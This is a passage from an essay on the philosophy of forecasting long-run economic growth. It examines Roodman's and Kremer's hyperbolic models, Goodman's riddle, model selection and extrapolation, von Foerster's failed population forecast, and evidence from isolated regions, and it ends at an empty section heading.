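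Graham Priest pointed out in 1976 that replacing the measured quantities with others that carry exactly the same information can change the simplest curve through the data, and with it the prediction. Any steadily rising curve becomes a straight line if we relabel each size with the year in which the curve reaches it. Scorzato (2025) extends the problem to scientific theories as a whole. He argues that any assumption that fits the data is simple or natural in some grue-like language, and concludes that Goodman's riddle and the problem of choosing between scientific models are essentially the same.

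Past observations can distinguish between some growth curves, whereas no emerald examined so far can distinguish "green" from "grue". An exponential curve and a hyperbola diverge within a long record, so the data can count against one of them. This is how Roodman could reject a constant average growth rate for world output. Goodman's problem remains for curves that are the same for every year so far. The last few decades of data equally support "world output grows at 3% a year" and "world output grows at 3% a year until 2040 and at 30% afterward".

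### Whether Akaike's theorem escapes the riddle

In 1997 Scott DeVito argued that the same objection defeats Forster and Sober's use of Akaike's theorem. They measure simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters, and DeVito claimed that redescribing the hypotheses can change that number. If so, the method can help someone choose between hypotheses only after they have chosen how to conceptualize the world, and it doesn't help with that choice.

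Forster replied that the number of adjustable parameters is a loose name for a quantity that Akaike's theorem guarantees does not depend on language. For example, we can write the family of straight lines as y = a + bt or, with an extra letter, as y = a + (c + d)t. The second formula appears to have three parameters, but only the sum of c and d affects the line, so the family still has two independent ways to vary. We can also pack two parameters into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536. But Akaike's theorem requires the line to vary smoothly with its parameters, and it does not vary smoothly with the packed number.

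The same holds when we change the scale. Replacing y with 1/y or log y changes the log-likelihood of every family by the same amount, provided we also translate the assumption about noise, so the differences in AIC stay the same. People often forget to translate it. They fit a line to the transformed data by least squares, as if the noise were equally large everywhere on the new scale. A 10% error in an early size of 1 and a 10% error in a later size of 1,000 are equal on the logarithmic scale. But the later error is a thousand times larger on the scale of y, and the earlier error is a thousand times larger on the scale of 1/y. A least-squares fit to 1/y will therefore follow the ancient figures closely and almost ignore the modern ones. This changes the hypothesis about errors, so it doesn't refute Forster's reply, but a reader who sees only a straight line on a graph may not notice the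 change.

Forster's reply is effective against the claim that the parameter count is arbitrary, but less so against the worry about which families to compare. The exponential family and the hyperbolic family with B fixed at 1 each have two adjustable parameters, so AIC penalizes them equally and ranks them by fit alone. In a third family, growth is exponential until 2040 and 30% a year afterward. The date and the later rate are fixed, so this family also has two adjustable parameters. It fits all existing data exactly as well as the exponential family, so it receives the same score.

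Fatollahi and Alishahi would exclude this family unless someone had a reason, independent of the data, for considering it. That rule is sensible, and it excludes an arbitrarily chosen date. But people judge what counts as an independent reason by their existing beliefs about the causes of change, which they formed by projecting some predicates and ignoring others. The rule therefore helps most in fields where background knowledge is good, and our background knowledge about the growth of the world economy over thousands of years is not good.

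### Which quantity to project

Economic history contains long periods of both steady and accelerating growth. Roodman notes that income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while his figures for world output show acceleration over ten millennia. Both trends are real, but they describe different quantities in different places.

Even within one country, the trend depends on which quantity is projected. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person grew at its average rate in both decades, total output grew by about 4.6% a year in the 1820s and 2.4% in the 2010s. A forecaster who projects income per person will expect steady growth, while one who projects total output may expect a further slowdown.

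The forecast also depends on how large a region the forecaster considers. Suppose a world has one region of size 99 that never grows and one of size 1 that grows by 2% a year. The annual growth rate of the world total is 0.02% at first, about 0.7% after 200 years and about 1.9% after 400 years. A forecaster who looked only at the total would see growth accelerating with size and might extend the pattern upward. Data for each region would show them two constant rates and lead them to conclude that the total can never grow faster than 2% a year. Hanson's sum of exponentials accelerates for the same reason.

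Hyperbolic growth is sensitive to borders in another way. As Roodman reports, Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors observed in 1960 that if two populations grow exponentially at the same rate, their union does too. Exponential growth therefore requires no interaction between the populations, but growth at a rate that depends on size does. If a hyperbolic economy with B = 1 grows by 2% a year and is divided into equal halves with no contact, each half should then grow by 1%, and so should the total. The law can hold for the whole world only to the extent that the world is one connected system, which it was not when the Americas were isolated. Roodman would have liked to test his model on separate regions before 1500, but Eurasia accounts for most of the world total, and he judged the American series too short and uncertain.

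He did test other quantities. Using the same method, the same starting date of 10,000 BCE and one figure per decade after 1950, he fitted his random process to four series:

| Series | B (standard error) | When the median path reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Gross world product | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047, starting from 2019 |
| World population | About half of Kremer's 1.03 | 2175, starting from 2019 |
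| World income per head | 1.70 (0.34) | By 6600 BCE, starting from 10,000 BCE |
| French income per head | 0.95 (0.26) | By 6600 BCE, starting from 10,000 BCE |

France stands in for the most advanced economies because its records are unusually long and it was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times. The dates in the last two rows come from simulated histories that begin at the start of the series, so they are a check on the model, not rival forecasts. The model fails this check badly, because the median simulated economy takes off more than eight thousand years too early. Income per head hardly moved for thousands of years and then rose steeply within a few centuries. Roodman suggests that this suddenness explains the high exponents. The exponents in turn help explain the early takeoff.

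The fits to population and gross world product are harder to dismiss, because their exponents are similar, yet their median dates are 128 years apart. The date for population has a standard error of about 48 years. Roodman attributes population's later date to the worldwide fall in fertility, which also seems to have raised the model's estimate of how noisy population growth is. A forecaster in 1960 might have treated population and output as nearly interchangeable, since one had followed the other for most of history. Using population instead of output now moves the projected explosion from the middle of this century to the second half of the next.

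The separate fits also cannot all be right. Output is population multiplied by income per head, so if output becomes infinite in 2047 and population does not, income per head has to become infinite in 2047. Roodman's own theoretical model, in which population, capital and technology feed into one another, implies that they all explode at the same moment. If population and income per head did follow hyperbolas toward a shared date, then, ignoring noise and depreciation, their exponents would determine the exponent for output:

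1/B for output = 1/B for population + 1/B for income per head

Exponents of about 0.52 and 1.70 imply an exponent of about 0.40 for output, whereas Roodman's direct estimate is 0.55. The standard errors could explain some of this gap, but the disagreement about dates is too large for any small correction to resolve.

Roodman trusts the fit to output more because people reinvest part of output in producing more output, so it makes sense for its growth to depend on its own level. Income per head is a ratio, and people don't reinvest it in this way. This is a causal argument, and its value depends on whether the mechanism is real. The model also describes income per head poorly, which gives some independent support for setting it aside. Goodness of fit does little to separate output from population, because the results for the two are broadly similar.

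How regular a quantity's growth looks depends on the starting date, so regularity alone cannot determine which quantity to project. Growth in income per person in leading economies has varied less over two centuries than growth in world output has over twelve thousand years, but that comparison favors the shorter record. Since 10,000 BCE, income per person shows the most abrupt change of all the series Roodman examined. Its growth looks steady from 1820 because that starting date leaves out the transition.

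### Entrenched growth rates

Goodman's test seems at first to favor a constant growth rate. Bankers, demographers and finance ministries have projected constant percentage rates for generations. Far fewer people have projected a rate that rises with size, and their best-known forecast, von Foerster's infinite population, was wrong because population growth later slowed instead.

But entrenchment decides between hypotheses only when their records are equally good. "World output grows at a constant rate" has clear counterexamples in the long record, so it fails before entrenchment matters. "World output grows at a rate that rises with its size" also has counterexamples if taken strictly, because growth has not risen since the 1960s, but it survives with a generous allowance for noise. "American income per person grows by about 1.7% a year" survives with a smaller allowance. These last two claims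 conflict only if we add assumptions about population and about how far other countries will catch up. We then have two supported hypotheses whose records differ in length and quality, and Goodman's rule was not designed to weigh such differences. If neither overrides the other, he would class both as nonprojectible.

The entrenchment of constant growth is also recent. A scholar in 1700 who projected the most familiar description of economic life would have predicted roughly stable incomes. People began to expect a steady percentage increase only after incomes had begun to rise, so this habit comes from the same two centuries that support the steady trend. Treating the habit as further evidence for the trend would count the same data twice.

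### Are forecasts of a break like grue?

A skeptic might say that anyone who predicts explosive growth is projecting a predicate like "grue". Growth in the richest countries has been steady for two hundred years, and the forecaster says that it will be steady until some date and something else afterward. This complaint looks fair to someone who starts from the steady trend. Roodman makes the opposite complaint, warning that declaring a complete structural break, after which the long acceleration no longer applies, risks "multiplying entities without necessity". As he describes it, the forecast of steady growth projects the predicate "accelerating until about 1960, then constant". Each side can present its own forecast as more of the same and the other's as a sudden change, just as speakers of the two color languages can.

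The charge would also rule out sound predictions, because some breaks are predictable. A kettle of water at sea level that warms by ten degrees a minute will stop warming at about 100 degrees Celsius. "Rises before minute t and stays level afterward" has the same form as "grue", yet nobody objects to projecting it. The time of the break follows from the boiling point, where water in countless other kettles has stopped warming. "Grue" is suspicious because nothing connects its date to the color of emeralds.

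A forecast of a break is therefore better supported if the forecaster can state it without naming a date, and if the same statement also describes earlier breaks. Hanson's forecast partly meets this standard. In his forecast, a new growth mode takes over after the old one has multiplied output by some large factor. This condition mentions no date and has past instances, but only a few, and Hanson had freedom in how he described them. The forecast that growth will jump when AI can do most human work also names a condition instead of a date. But that condition has never been met, so the forecaster has to argue without past instances that it would produce the jump.

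Those who expect steady growth have to meet the same standard. They can meet it for population growth, because birth rates fell in one country after another as people became richer and better educated, which describes the slowdown without referring to any particular year. The fall in births does not by itself explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at nearly the same rate since 1820, or how long that will continue.

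## Extrapolation beyond the observed period

Interpolation uses a fitted curve to estimate a value within the range of the observations, such as a country's population between two censuses, while extrapolation estimates a value outside that range. Any forecast of explosive growth is an extrapolation to later dates and a larger economy than any in the record. It is also an extrapolation to faster growth, since 30% a year is about four times the world economy's highest annual growth rate since 1950. Methods that work well for interpolation, including Akaike's, can fail badly for extrapolation.

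### The same-process assumption

Akaike's theorem estimates how well a family's best-fitting curve will predict new data. In an appendix to their 1994 paper, Forster and Sober assume that the new data come from the same true curve as the old. They add in a footnote that the X-values, the positions of the observations along the horizontal axis, must come from the same process as before. If the old X-values lie between 0 and 10, the new ones will too, spread out in much the same way.

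Forecasts of world output do not meet the second condition, because history cannot be rerun from 10,000 BCE to produce new observations by the same process as the old ones. If the horizontal axis shows dates, all the new observations come after all the old ones. If it shows the size of the economy, almost all the new observations will be larger than the old ones, unless output collapses.

The first condition might still hold, since the economy could go on growing by the same rule. But the theorem assumes this, so it cannot provide evidence for it. A regime change would make the assumption false, and a good score on the old data does not indicate whether one will occur.

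Even when the same rule continues, extrapolation makes estimation errors far more costly. Suppose the true relation is a straight line, and there are observations at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 25, with noise of variance 1. Someone fits a line and a parabola. The table gives the average squared distance between each fitted curve and the truth:

| Where the prediction applies | Line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
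| x = 13, the middle of the data | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| x = 25, the edge of the data | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| x = 50, far outside | 1.1 | 33 |

The parabola's extra parameter adds an average of 0.04 to the squared error over the 25 observed points, and Akaike's penalty is designed to correct for this. At x = 50 the same parameter adds about 32, or 800 times as much.

Choosing the simpler curve does not make extrapolation safe. Suppose the true relation bends so slightly that the line and the parabola predict equally well within the data. At x = 50, the line will then be off by nearly six units, and the parabola will typically be off by about as much.

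Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, note that AIC and its variants estimate in-sample error, which is often the wrong quantity for predictions at points outside the sample. They propose estimators that also apply to those points. Other statisticians have developed criteria that may select a different family for each point to be predicted. Forster himself later argued that extrapolation errors differ from errors in estimating parameters, and that standard model selection methods mainly deal with the latter. He thought simplicity might also help control extrapolation errors, but Akaike's theorem does not show that it does.

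### How far the forecast reaches

The size of an extrapolation depends on the scale used to measure it. With Roodman's preferred values, the growth rate is about 7% at 2019 output and reaches 30% when the economy is about fourteen times larger, at roughly $1,000 trillion. In dollars, this is far beyond anything observed. On a logarithmic scale, it is moderate, because output had already grown 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE and a further fourteen-fold increase would extend that range by a quarter. In time, it is tiny, because the curve reaches that output about 20 years after 2019, while the record covers twelve thousand years.

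The logarithmic scale seems the fairest of these for a law that relates growth to size. Even on that scale, there is only limited reason to trust the extrapolation, because the curve fits worst in the part of the record nearest to the forecast.

Roodman cites Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret infinities like the one in this curve as a sign that a model has left the range where it applies and that a change of regime is coming. Roodman's example is that the equation treats innovation and reinvestment as continuous and their effects as instantaneous, which may be accurate enough when the economy grows by 1% a year but perhaps not at 1% an hour. The example does not show where between those rates the approximation breaks down. The forecast of explosive growth depends on the approximation holding at 30% a year, which no past observation of the world economy can test.

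### Forecasting after a structural break

Economists often call a regime change a structural break. In the 1990s the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic models that fit the past well often forecast badly. They found that the most damaging breaks are shifts in the long-run average that a model's forecasts revert to. After such a shift, the best-fitting model can forecast worse than a crude rule such as "next year will be like this year".

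Suppose, for example, that growth has varied randomly around an average of 5% for fifty years, with a variance of 1. A forecaster who has estimated the average predicts 5% every year and has an average squared error of 1. A rival who repeats last year's figure has an average squared error of 2, because last year's noise adds to this year's. If the average then drops to 2% and the first forecaster keeps predicting 5%, those predictions will be three points too high on average, and their average squared error will rise to 10. The rival will do badly in the first year and then return to an average squared error of 2.

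Adding the new data to the old improves the estimate only slowly, because the long record that made the first forecaster's estimate precise now outweighs the new data. Ten years after the break, the average over all sixty years is still 4.5%.

Someone who fits a curve to twelve thousand years of output is in a similar position if the growth process changed in the twentieth century. Crude rules such as "more of the same" have the opposite weakness, because they work well after a break has happened but don't help anticipate the next one. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.19% a year between 1500 and 1700. Projecting that rate from 1700 gives output of about $500 billion in 1820, but actual output was $741 billion.

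### What happened to von Foerster's forecast

The best-known projection from a hyperbolic curve has had more than sixty years of testing. The equation that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in 1960 was:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they probably estimated that date somewhat informally first and then fitted the rest by ordinary least squares. The growth rate implied by the equation is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. It therefore rises slowly at first and then very fast:

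| Year | Growth on the curve | Actual growth | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 1.9% (average for the 1950s) | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 2.1% | 1.8% | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 3.7% | 1.3% | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 14% | 1.0% | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

For the beginning of October 2026, about six weeks before the date, the formula gives a population of about 1.4 trillion. In 2024, the United Nations projected a 2026 population of about 8.3 billion, growing by a little under 0.9% a year.

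The failure was hard to see in the population totals for a long time. Actual population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s, so a reader who checked only the totals could have concluded that the forecast was, if anything, too low. But the growth rate had peaked in 1968, and by 1980 it was below the curve's rate and falling. The total reflects all past growth, so it responds slowly to a change in the rate. Likewise, a curve can fit the level of world output well even if output has grown at a different rate from the curve's for several decades.

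The published margin of error was also too small to account for the forecast's failure. Von Foerster and his co-authors gave the date as 2026.87 plus or minus 5.5 years. Moving it later by twice that margin, to late 2037, still implies population growth of 5.5% in 2020, more than five times the actual figure. The margin covered uncertainty about the curve's parameters but assumed that the curve itself was right, so it left out the possibility that people would have fewer children as they became richer.

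A forecaster in 1960 who ignored the longer history and projected annual growth of 1.9% would have expected about 6.4 billion people in 2000 and 9.3 billion in 2020. Both figures are too high, but 9.3 billion is far closer to the actual 2020 population than 27 billion. A curve that summarized two thousand years of population growth therefore did much worse over sixty years than a guess based on the previous decade.

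### Roodman's sequential test

Output has not departed from its curve so dramatically, and testing that curve takes more care because a model fitted to the whole record has already used the observations that could test it. Roodman therefore also ran a sequential test. For each date, he fitted his random process only to earlier data, simulated 10,000 histories forward from the last of them, and recorded where actual output fell among the simulated values. The simulations allowed for uncertainty about the parameters as well as for historical accidents.

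For 1820, for example, Roodman fitted the model to the data up to 1700. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories, so only about one in twenty had grown more. He plots 14 such results, for dates from 1600 to 2019. Those for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though their fits included some of the earlier rapid growth. If the model were right, a series of 14 results would include three in a row above the 90th percentile only about 1% of the time.

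The recent results are low. Roodman's technical paper dates the low values from 1960 and his plainer account from 1990, probably because the percentiles decline gradually and there is no obvious point at which they become low. Comparing growth with the size of the economy helps to explain the timing. The next table uses Maddison's output estimates for 1960 and 1980, Roodman's series for 2000 and 2019, and the growth rates that Roodman's preferred values imply at each size, ignoring noise:

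| Year | Output (1990 dollars) | Growth implied at that size | Actual average growth afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $8.4 trillion | 2.1% | 5.0% (to 1970) |
| 1980 | $20 trillion | 3.4% | 3.1% (to 1990) |
| 2000 | $37 trillion | 4.8% | 3.7% (to 2019) |
| 2019 | $74 trillion | 7% | about 3% (to 2026) |

Growth in the 1960s was more than twice as fast as the curve implies. It fell below the implied rate only around 1980, and the gap has widened since, more because the implied rate rose than because actual growth fell. The so-called slowdown after 1960 is therefore partly the end of an exceptional boom and partly that growth did not accelerate as the curve implies it should have.

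The two runs of errors are also connected. Each time Roodman added data from the industrial period, the acceleration in those data made the refitted model predict faster growth for the following decades. A model that represented the nineteenth century as a one-time jump would have predicted less growth afterward.

This is a better test than a close fit to the full record, and the model does not do well on it. But passing would have been weaker evidence than it sounds. The test covers fairly short steps, in which output grew by a factor of at most about 2.5, whereas explosive growth lies fourteen-fold beyond the data. And Roodman, like everyone who proposes a growth curve, already knew the shape of the record when he chose his equation.

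### Growth since 2019

Observations after 2019 have no such problem, since Roodman published in June 2020 and could not have used them. His fit to all the data since 1 million BCE makes a somewhat gentler prediction than his preferred one, so it gives the curve a better chance. Roodman reports s = 0.000149 and B = 0.518, with output in billions of dollars. For the 2019 output of $73.6 trillion, and ignoring noise, the implied growth rate is:

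0.000149 × 73,600^0.518 = 0.049, or about 5% a year

An economy that followed this curve from 2019 would be growing by 6% a year in 2026 and would have reached about $108 trillion. Actual growth has averaged about 3% a year, including the pandemic, which puts output near $90 trillion. For an economy of that size, the formula still implies growth of 5.5% a year, but in October 2025 the International Monetary Fund projected 3.1% for 2026.

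Seven years of data are too few to reject the model, because its noise allows a wide range of outcomes. Roodman's preferred values, which imply faster growth, predict output of about $130 trillion by 2026. Actual output is far below that, but that version is so noisy that the shortfall is only between one and two standard deviations. Projecting the 2010s' average growth of 3.6% would have given about $94 trillion, an error of around 5%.

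Another symptom is that the predicted date of infinite output keeps moving later. Without noise, the full-sample curve reaches infinity in 2058 when started from 2019 output, but in 2061 when started from 2026 output. In the preferred version, adding the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the median explosion year from 2031 to 2047, so the explosion came only three years closer in nineteen years. A forecast can move back like this for a while and still prove right, but someone who had planned around the earlier date would have been misled.

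### Refutation, deviation or break

The slowdown refutes the curve if the curve is an exact law, or even a law with small errors. It is less clear whether it refutes Roodman's random process, which allows long stretches of bad luck, although that process had already failed his test of independence. The looser claim that growth tends to rise with size over thousands of years survives, but it gives no date, and a forecast for this century needs at least a rough one.

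Roodman thinks it is hard to rule out that the recent steadiness is a temporary deviation, perhaps lasting a century, after which acceleration will resume. In his plainer account, he adds that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because growth is faster now than in the distant past, so every slowdown before the present one must have ended, whatever caused it.

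The slowdown since 1960 is also unusually long when measured in doublings of output. Sixty years is a short part of a twelve-thousand-year record, but growth on a hyperbola accelerates with each doubling, however long the doubling takes. World output has doubled three times since 1960. With an exponent of 0.55, that should have more than tripled the growth rate, but the rate fell from 5% to about 3%. The period from 200 BCE to 900 CE, one of the slow periods in the population record, was a much weaker test of the curve, because population rose by only about half in those eleven centuries.

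The remaining possibility is a structural break around 1960, after which growth no longer rose with size. This fits the last six decades best, but its proponents chose the date after seeing the data, which gives it an advantage. It also needs at least two more parameters, a date and a new growth rate. The population growth rate peaked in the same decade and then halved, which gives the break some independent support, since population growth may help drive output.

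Even if the growth process changed in 1960, steady growth is not a safe forecast, because the process could change again, toward either faster or slower growth. Roodman describes the conventional expectation as world growth settling at 2.5% a year or less during this century. That forecast is also an extrapolation, and it assumes that no further break occurs.

The choice between a temporary deviation and a break matters less for forecasts of the next few decades than for the long run. A temporary deviation implies that acceleration will eventually resume, but the curve can't be used to predict when, because it contains no such deviation. Forecasters who hold either view have therefore given up the date of 2047. In the long run, the deviation view still treats the old record as evidence of another acceleration, while the break view discounts much of it. I think the data since 1960 favor a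 break, but sixty years of data from one economy cannot show that it is permanent.

### From population to output

After population diverged from its fitted curve, writers on long-run growth shifted their focus to output, which had stayed closer to its own. A critic could call this shift ad hoc, meaning that its only purpose is to save an idea from a failed prediction. Philosophers have long debated the more general question of whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it.

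*State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, surveys this debate. Predictivists hold that successful predictions generally support a theory better than accommodated evidence does, and accommodationists deny that there is any difference. Most predictivists now accept that accommodated evidence gives some support, and they no longer require a prediction to come before the observation. Evidence is "use-novel" if the scientist did not use it to construct the theory, even if it was already available.

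By this standard, the years between 1960 and 2019 give the output curve little support, because Hanson and Roodman already knew that output growth had slowed less than population growth. Roodman mentions this contrast when he explains why the subject still deserves attention. The older evidence does not favor output over population either, because the two series record almost the same history before 1800.

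Roodman prefers output to population because he considers it the better indicator of an economy's capacity for innovation. That reason would make sense even if population had stayed on its curve, so it is too strong to call the change a purely ad hoc rescue. But a good reason for studying a quantity is not evidence that its curve will continue. Moving to output also weakens the link to Kremer's theory, in which more people produce more ideas. If the number of people matters that much, slower population growth should slow output growth too.

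Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that a successful prediction is valuable only as evidence that a scientist has not overfitted the data, and that it has no further value once AIC has established this. Douglas and Magnus reply that AIC depends on assumptions that may not hold, so successful predictions remain an important supplement to it. Their reply is especially convincing for long-run growth, where a good AIC score cannot make up for a lack of successful predictions because the observations are few and interdependent and the process may have changed.

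Future growth data could give the output curve such support. With Roodman's full-sample parameter values, a 2019 start and no noise, the curve implies growth of about 7% a year in 2030 and 11% in 2040. The curve was fitted without data from those years, and the conventional forecast is 2.5% or less. Sustained growth near the higher rates would be strong evidence that world output grows faster as it gets larger, although it would not by itself show why.

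## What a causal mechanism adds to a fitted curve

Suppose the water in a reservoir has risen by two centimeters a day for a month. A line through the readings gives a level for any later date. An engineer who knows that a river feeds the reservoir, and that water spills over the dam at ten meters, also knows that the rise will stop there, and that a drought would stop it sooner. She may also prefer to project volume instead of depth, because the valley widens toward the top. She could not have learned any of this from the readings. A mechanism for economic growth would similarly have to specify the conditions under which output accelerates, what would end the acceleration, and which variable to project.

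### Laws, trends and the facts behind them

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argues against the idea that history follows laws of development. A law in his sense applies wherever certain conditions hold, as the law of gravitation does. A trend occurs in a particular place and period, and lasts only while the conditions behind it last. Popper's example was population growth, and he warned that a trend could persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Von Foerster and his co-authors published their population forecast in 1960, and population growth peaked in 1968.

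The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because most useful generalizations outside fundamental physics also depend on conditions. Kepler's law of planetary orbits holds only because the sun is far heavier than the planets and nothing else massive comes near. Popper accepted that scientists can explain a trend by laws and stated conditions, and can then expect it to continue as long as those conditions last. So calling the acceleration of output a trend doesn't discredit a forecast based on it, but the forecaster has to name the conditions the trend depends on and give a reason to expect them to last.

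John Norton goes further in "A Material Theory of Induction" (2003). He argues that facts about the subject matter, rather than any universal rule, justify inductive inferences. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, probably all bismuth does. An inference of the same form would be unjustified for samples of wax that melt at 91°C, because samples of an element like bismuth generally share their physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. On this view, projecting a growth curve is justified only if the economies of 3000 BCE and 2030 are alike in whatever makes growth depend on size.

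Critics object that the facts Norton uses to justify inductions need inductive support themselves. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by generalizing from samples, and that generalization relied on further facts, with no obvious end to the chain. Norton replies that the facts of a mature science support one another and need no single foundation. That may be a fair answer for chemistry, but the study of long-run growth has no comparable body of facts. The claim that would justify projecting the growth curve is less certain than the curve's fit to past data.

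James Woodward's test in *Making Things Happen* (2003) is whether a relationship is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold when an outside intervention changes one of its variables. A falling barometer precedes storms, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. A relationship may be invariant under some changes but not others. For world output, the test is whether growth would speed up if an outside event made the economy larger.

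Nobody can enlarge the world economy as an experiment, but Woodward allows hypothetical interventions. A deeper problem is that the economy could become larger in several ways. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines illustrated this problem with total cholesterol, which has no single effect on the heart because it combines two kinds that act differently. World output is probably similar. Doubling it by doubling the number of engineers would affect innovation differently from doubling it by discovering oil. A forecaster may therefore do better to project whichever component of output produces new ideas.

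In a related warning, known to economists as the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the relationships in economic models summarize people's decisions, so these relationships shift when people have reason to decide differently. In American data from the 1960s, higher inflation went with lower unemployment. But if a government allowed more inflation in order to reduce unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the relationship would disappear. Lucas wanted models built on preferences and technology, which he thought a change of policy would not affect.

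But preferences and technology can change too. In 1995, Neil Ericsson and John Irons found very little evidence that the Lucas critique had mattered in practice for the relationships economists had tested. Lucas's worry may be exaggerated over a few years of ordinary policy, but it is much harder to dismiss over several centuries, because any account of long-run growth depends on how many children people have, and the way parents decide this has changed.

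### From more people to more ideas

The mechanism Kremer proposed starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning one person's use of an idea leaves it available to everyone else. A plow takes the same effort to invent whether a village or a continent will use it. A larger population makes more inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Better technology raises output, and for most of history, more output supported more people instead of making each person richer.

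Hyperbolic growth follows in a few lines. Let A be the level of technology and P the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is:

output = A × P^α

The power α is less than 1 because each additional worker has less land to work with. Output per person is then A × P^(α−1). If births and deaths keep this at subsistence, A has to grow in proportion to P^(1−α), which gives:

population growth rate = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

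If every person has the same chance of inventing something, the growth rate of A is g × P, where g is research productivity per person. Substituting this gives:

population growth rate = g × P / (1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent B of 1. Kremer puts α at roughly two-thirds, so a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

The result does not depend on such convenient assumptions about research. Following Charles Jones, Kremer also considered a more general rule in which the number of new ideas per year is g × P^ψ × A^φ. Here ψ is below 1 if people duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they inspire one another. The power φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is 1 in the simple model, and a value below 1 means that each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last. The scale exponent becomes:

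B = ψ − (1 − α) × (1 − φ)

If ψ is 1 and α is two-thirds, B is 0.67 when φ is 0, 0.33 when φ is −1, and zero only when φ falls to −2. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, because the population looking for them keeps growing.

A causal mechanism, unlike a fitted curve, identifies the conditions that acceleration depends on. If the mechanism is right, acceleration requires that ideas can spread, that extra output turns into extra people, and that discoveries don't become harder too quickly. While these conditions hold, population and output rise together, and a forecaster can project either one. If extra output stops turning into extra people, population and output no longer rise together.

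### Kremer's test on isolated regions

A proper test of the theory needs regions that had no contact, because the theory makes no prediction about countries that exchange ideas. Kremer's example of such a country is Belgium, which is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere, not because it has many inventors. Rising seas isolated several regions at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, when they covered the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island near Tasmania.

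If larger populations make more inventions, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have been ahead when Europeans renewed contact. Kremer compared them around the year 1500. He also calculated the densities that his simple model predicts, choosing research productivity so that the model matches the Old World:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in the model |
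|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The population of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated it. Kremer put the probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

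These regions are valuable evidence because they bear on the period before 1700, when we could not tell from the population series alone whether growth was accelerating. The industrial revolution cannot have produced this result. But there are only five cases, and the odds assume that every order would be equally likely if population did not matter. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates, and either would favor the same regions. The estimates of density for Australia and Tasmania overlap, so their order depends on comparing their tools. If we treat them as tied, the odds for the four inhabited regions become 1 in 12.

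The predicted densities add little. The figure for the Americas is about a sixth of the actual one. Kremer could raise it to about 0.2 by assuming more people at the start and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, which shows how far the assumptions can change the result. The Old World figure is extremely unstable, since a starting population just 1% larger would have become infinite in the model before 1500. Kremer warned about rough data, differences in land quality and the model's sensitivity to its starting values.

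Researchers have since disputed the Tasmanian case. Kremer drew on Jared Diamond's 1993 Discover article, *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, and noted that Tasmanians had once made bone tools but lost the skill. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich later built a model of such losses. In it, learners usually copy an expert imperfectly, but in a large group someone will occasionally do better than the expert, and others can copy that person instead. A small group has fewer of these lucky learners, so its skills may decline. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that this model mostly holds under more cautious assumptions about how skills vary and whom people copy, although a related model of the Stone Age does not.

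The evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* reports that islands with small populations had simpler tools at early European contact. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions small populations that kept highly complex technologies. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, showed that in formal models, population matters much less under a different definition of complexity, and the available evidence does not settle which definition is right.

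*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which successive participants built paper planes after studying earlier ones. The planes improved when each person learned from one predecessor but not when they learned from two or four, perhaps because people could not keep so many designs in mind. The paper also cites an archaeological review which argues that Tasmanian culture did not become simpler overall, since Tasmanians went on to make stone tools, clothes and canoes more complex than the lost bone tools. A short experiment with paper planes can't show much about ten thousand years of cultural change. Still, this research supports at most a tendency for larger connected populations to have better technology, not the strict proportion between population and the rate of invention that a dated forecast would need.

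### Where the loop broke

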